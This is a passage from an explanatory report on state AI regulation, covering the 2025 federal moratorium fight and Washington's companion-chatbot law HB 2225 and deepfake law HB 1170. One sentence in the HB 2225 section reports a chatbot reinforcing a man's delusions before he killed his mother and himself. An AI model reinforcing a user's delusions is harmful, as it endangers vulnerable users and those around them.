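In a November 2025 interview with Clark Westmont, who writes a newsletter, he defended regulation, saying that "competition can happen inside guardrails" because consumer protection makes room for ethical companies. These are his latest dated public remarks. The coalition called him its CEO at the time, and there is no sign that he has left, but he seems to have made no widely reported statements in the second half of 2026.

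### The moratorium and federal preemption

All of this work depends on states being free to regulate AI. In 2025 congressional Republicans put a clause in their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. This was federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, but without any federal rules to replace the state laws.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for the moratorium in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, warning that more than 1,000 pending measures threatened companies with "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". That number exaggerates the problem, since most bills never become law, as the coalition's own count shows. But 73 new laws in a year is still a lot for a start-up to follow.

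In an unsigned statement on June 26, the Transparency Coalition (2025) called the clause a "gag order" and predicted "catastrophic consequences for consumer safety". It accepted that federal law would override state laws once Congress passed its own rules, which fits Eleveld's hope that state action would lead to a national standard. The statement went too far in saying that companies could release dangerous products "with complete impunity". As Thierer noted, states could still have passed rules that applied to every technology alike, and ordinary fraud and injury law would have remained. The clause threatened laws written specifically for AI, such as AB 2013.

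Republican leaders cut the ban to five years and added exceptions for laws protecting children and personal likeness, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Senators Marsha Blackburn and Maria Cantwell that removed the ban altogether. The coalition was a small group among the ban's many opponents. Attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had also opposed it, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. McMillan was once Cantwell's national finance director, but nothing on record connects the coalition to the amendment.

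The next day, Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) predicted that the industry would keep pushing for preemption, and it did. Late that year, supporters of preemption threatened to put it into the annual defense bill, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry. In December, President Trump signed an executive order threatening to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national framework. States kept passing AI laws anyway, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

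Under the December order, the administration's proposed legislation should not override state laws on child safety. Federal regulators were also to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. The coalition's newer cause, child safety, is therefore now politically safer than its original one, AI disclosure.

### Washington's HB 2225 and HB 1170

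Washington's HB 2225 regulates companion chatbots, which imitate a continuing human relationship with the user. Governor Bob Ferguson requested the bill, Representative Lisa Callan sponsored it, and its drafters borrowed partly from a California law. Jaisimha testified for it on January 14, 2026, according to Pincus's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*. The coalition therefore supported the bill, but there is little reason to think the coalition was responsible for the law.

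The state enacted HB 2225 in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown summarizes the requirements in *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). A chatbot must disclose that it is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, or every hour if the company knows the user is a minor or aims the product at minors. In those cases, the company must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content and techniques that manipulate the user into prolonging an emotional relationship. For all users, it must have a published procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thinking and referring the person to a crisis line.

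Critics attacked the bill from both sides. Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association said that letting individuals sue would expose companies to "sweeping liability", according to HeraldNet's *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI* (2026). That seems exaggerated, because people would sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows private claims for injury to "business or property" but not for personal injury. Parents of an injured child would need to bring an ordinary injury suit to recover most of their losses.

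The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) makes a better objection, at least to the wording. The libertarian think tank pointed out that terms such as "suggestive dialogue" are hard to define, and that extra duties toward known minors could push companies to collect more personal information to check users' ages. This is a real drawback for a law backed by a group that also wants companies to collect less data. The foundation preferred concrete duties, such as the disclosures and the crisis procedure, and suggested a legal defense for companies that carried them out in good faith.

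Jon Pincus, who writes a privacy newsletter in Bellevue, thought the bill was too weak. He wanted the ban on manipulation to protect adults as well, citing the case of a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The final law limits that ban to minors. Pincus also objected to an early draft's definition, which covered only chatbots that asked unprompted personal questions. He said a developer could avoid it by having the chatbot make leading statements instead. The final definition dropped that condition.

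HB 1170, which deals with deepfakes, requires generative AI companies with more than a million users to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to offer a tool for detecting them. A House committee passed it along party lines in 2025, but it never reached the floor. Jaisimha told the same committee in January 2026 that "things have only been worse" since then. Harris replied that people can remove watermarks and that no single method reliably detects AI content in every format. She was right about watermarks, and the coalition itself had published an article headed "Watermarking alone will not solve AI-generated content abuse". But a partial tool can still help a voter or a journalist check a suspicious video. Ferguson also signed HB 1170 in March 2026.

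Chatbot laws have since spread quickly, and twelve states had them by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). One was Hawaii, where the coalition had testified on two chatbot bills that spring, according to Digital Democracy's *The Transparency Coalition.AI (TCAI)*. Tech companies have adapted by helping to write the bills. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that they were trying to word the rules to exempt some of their key products.
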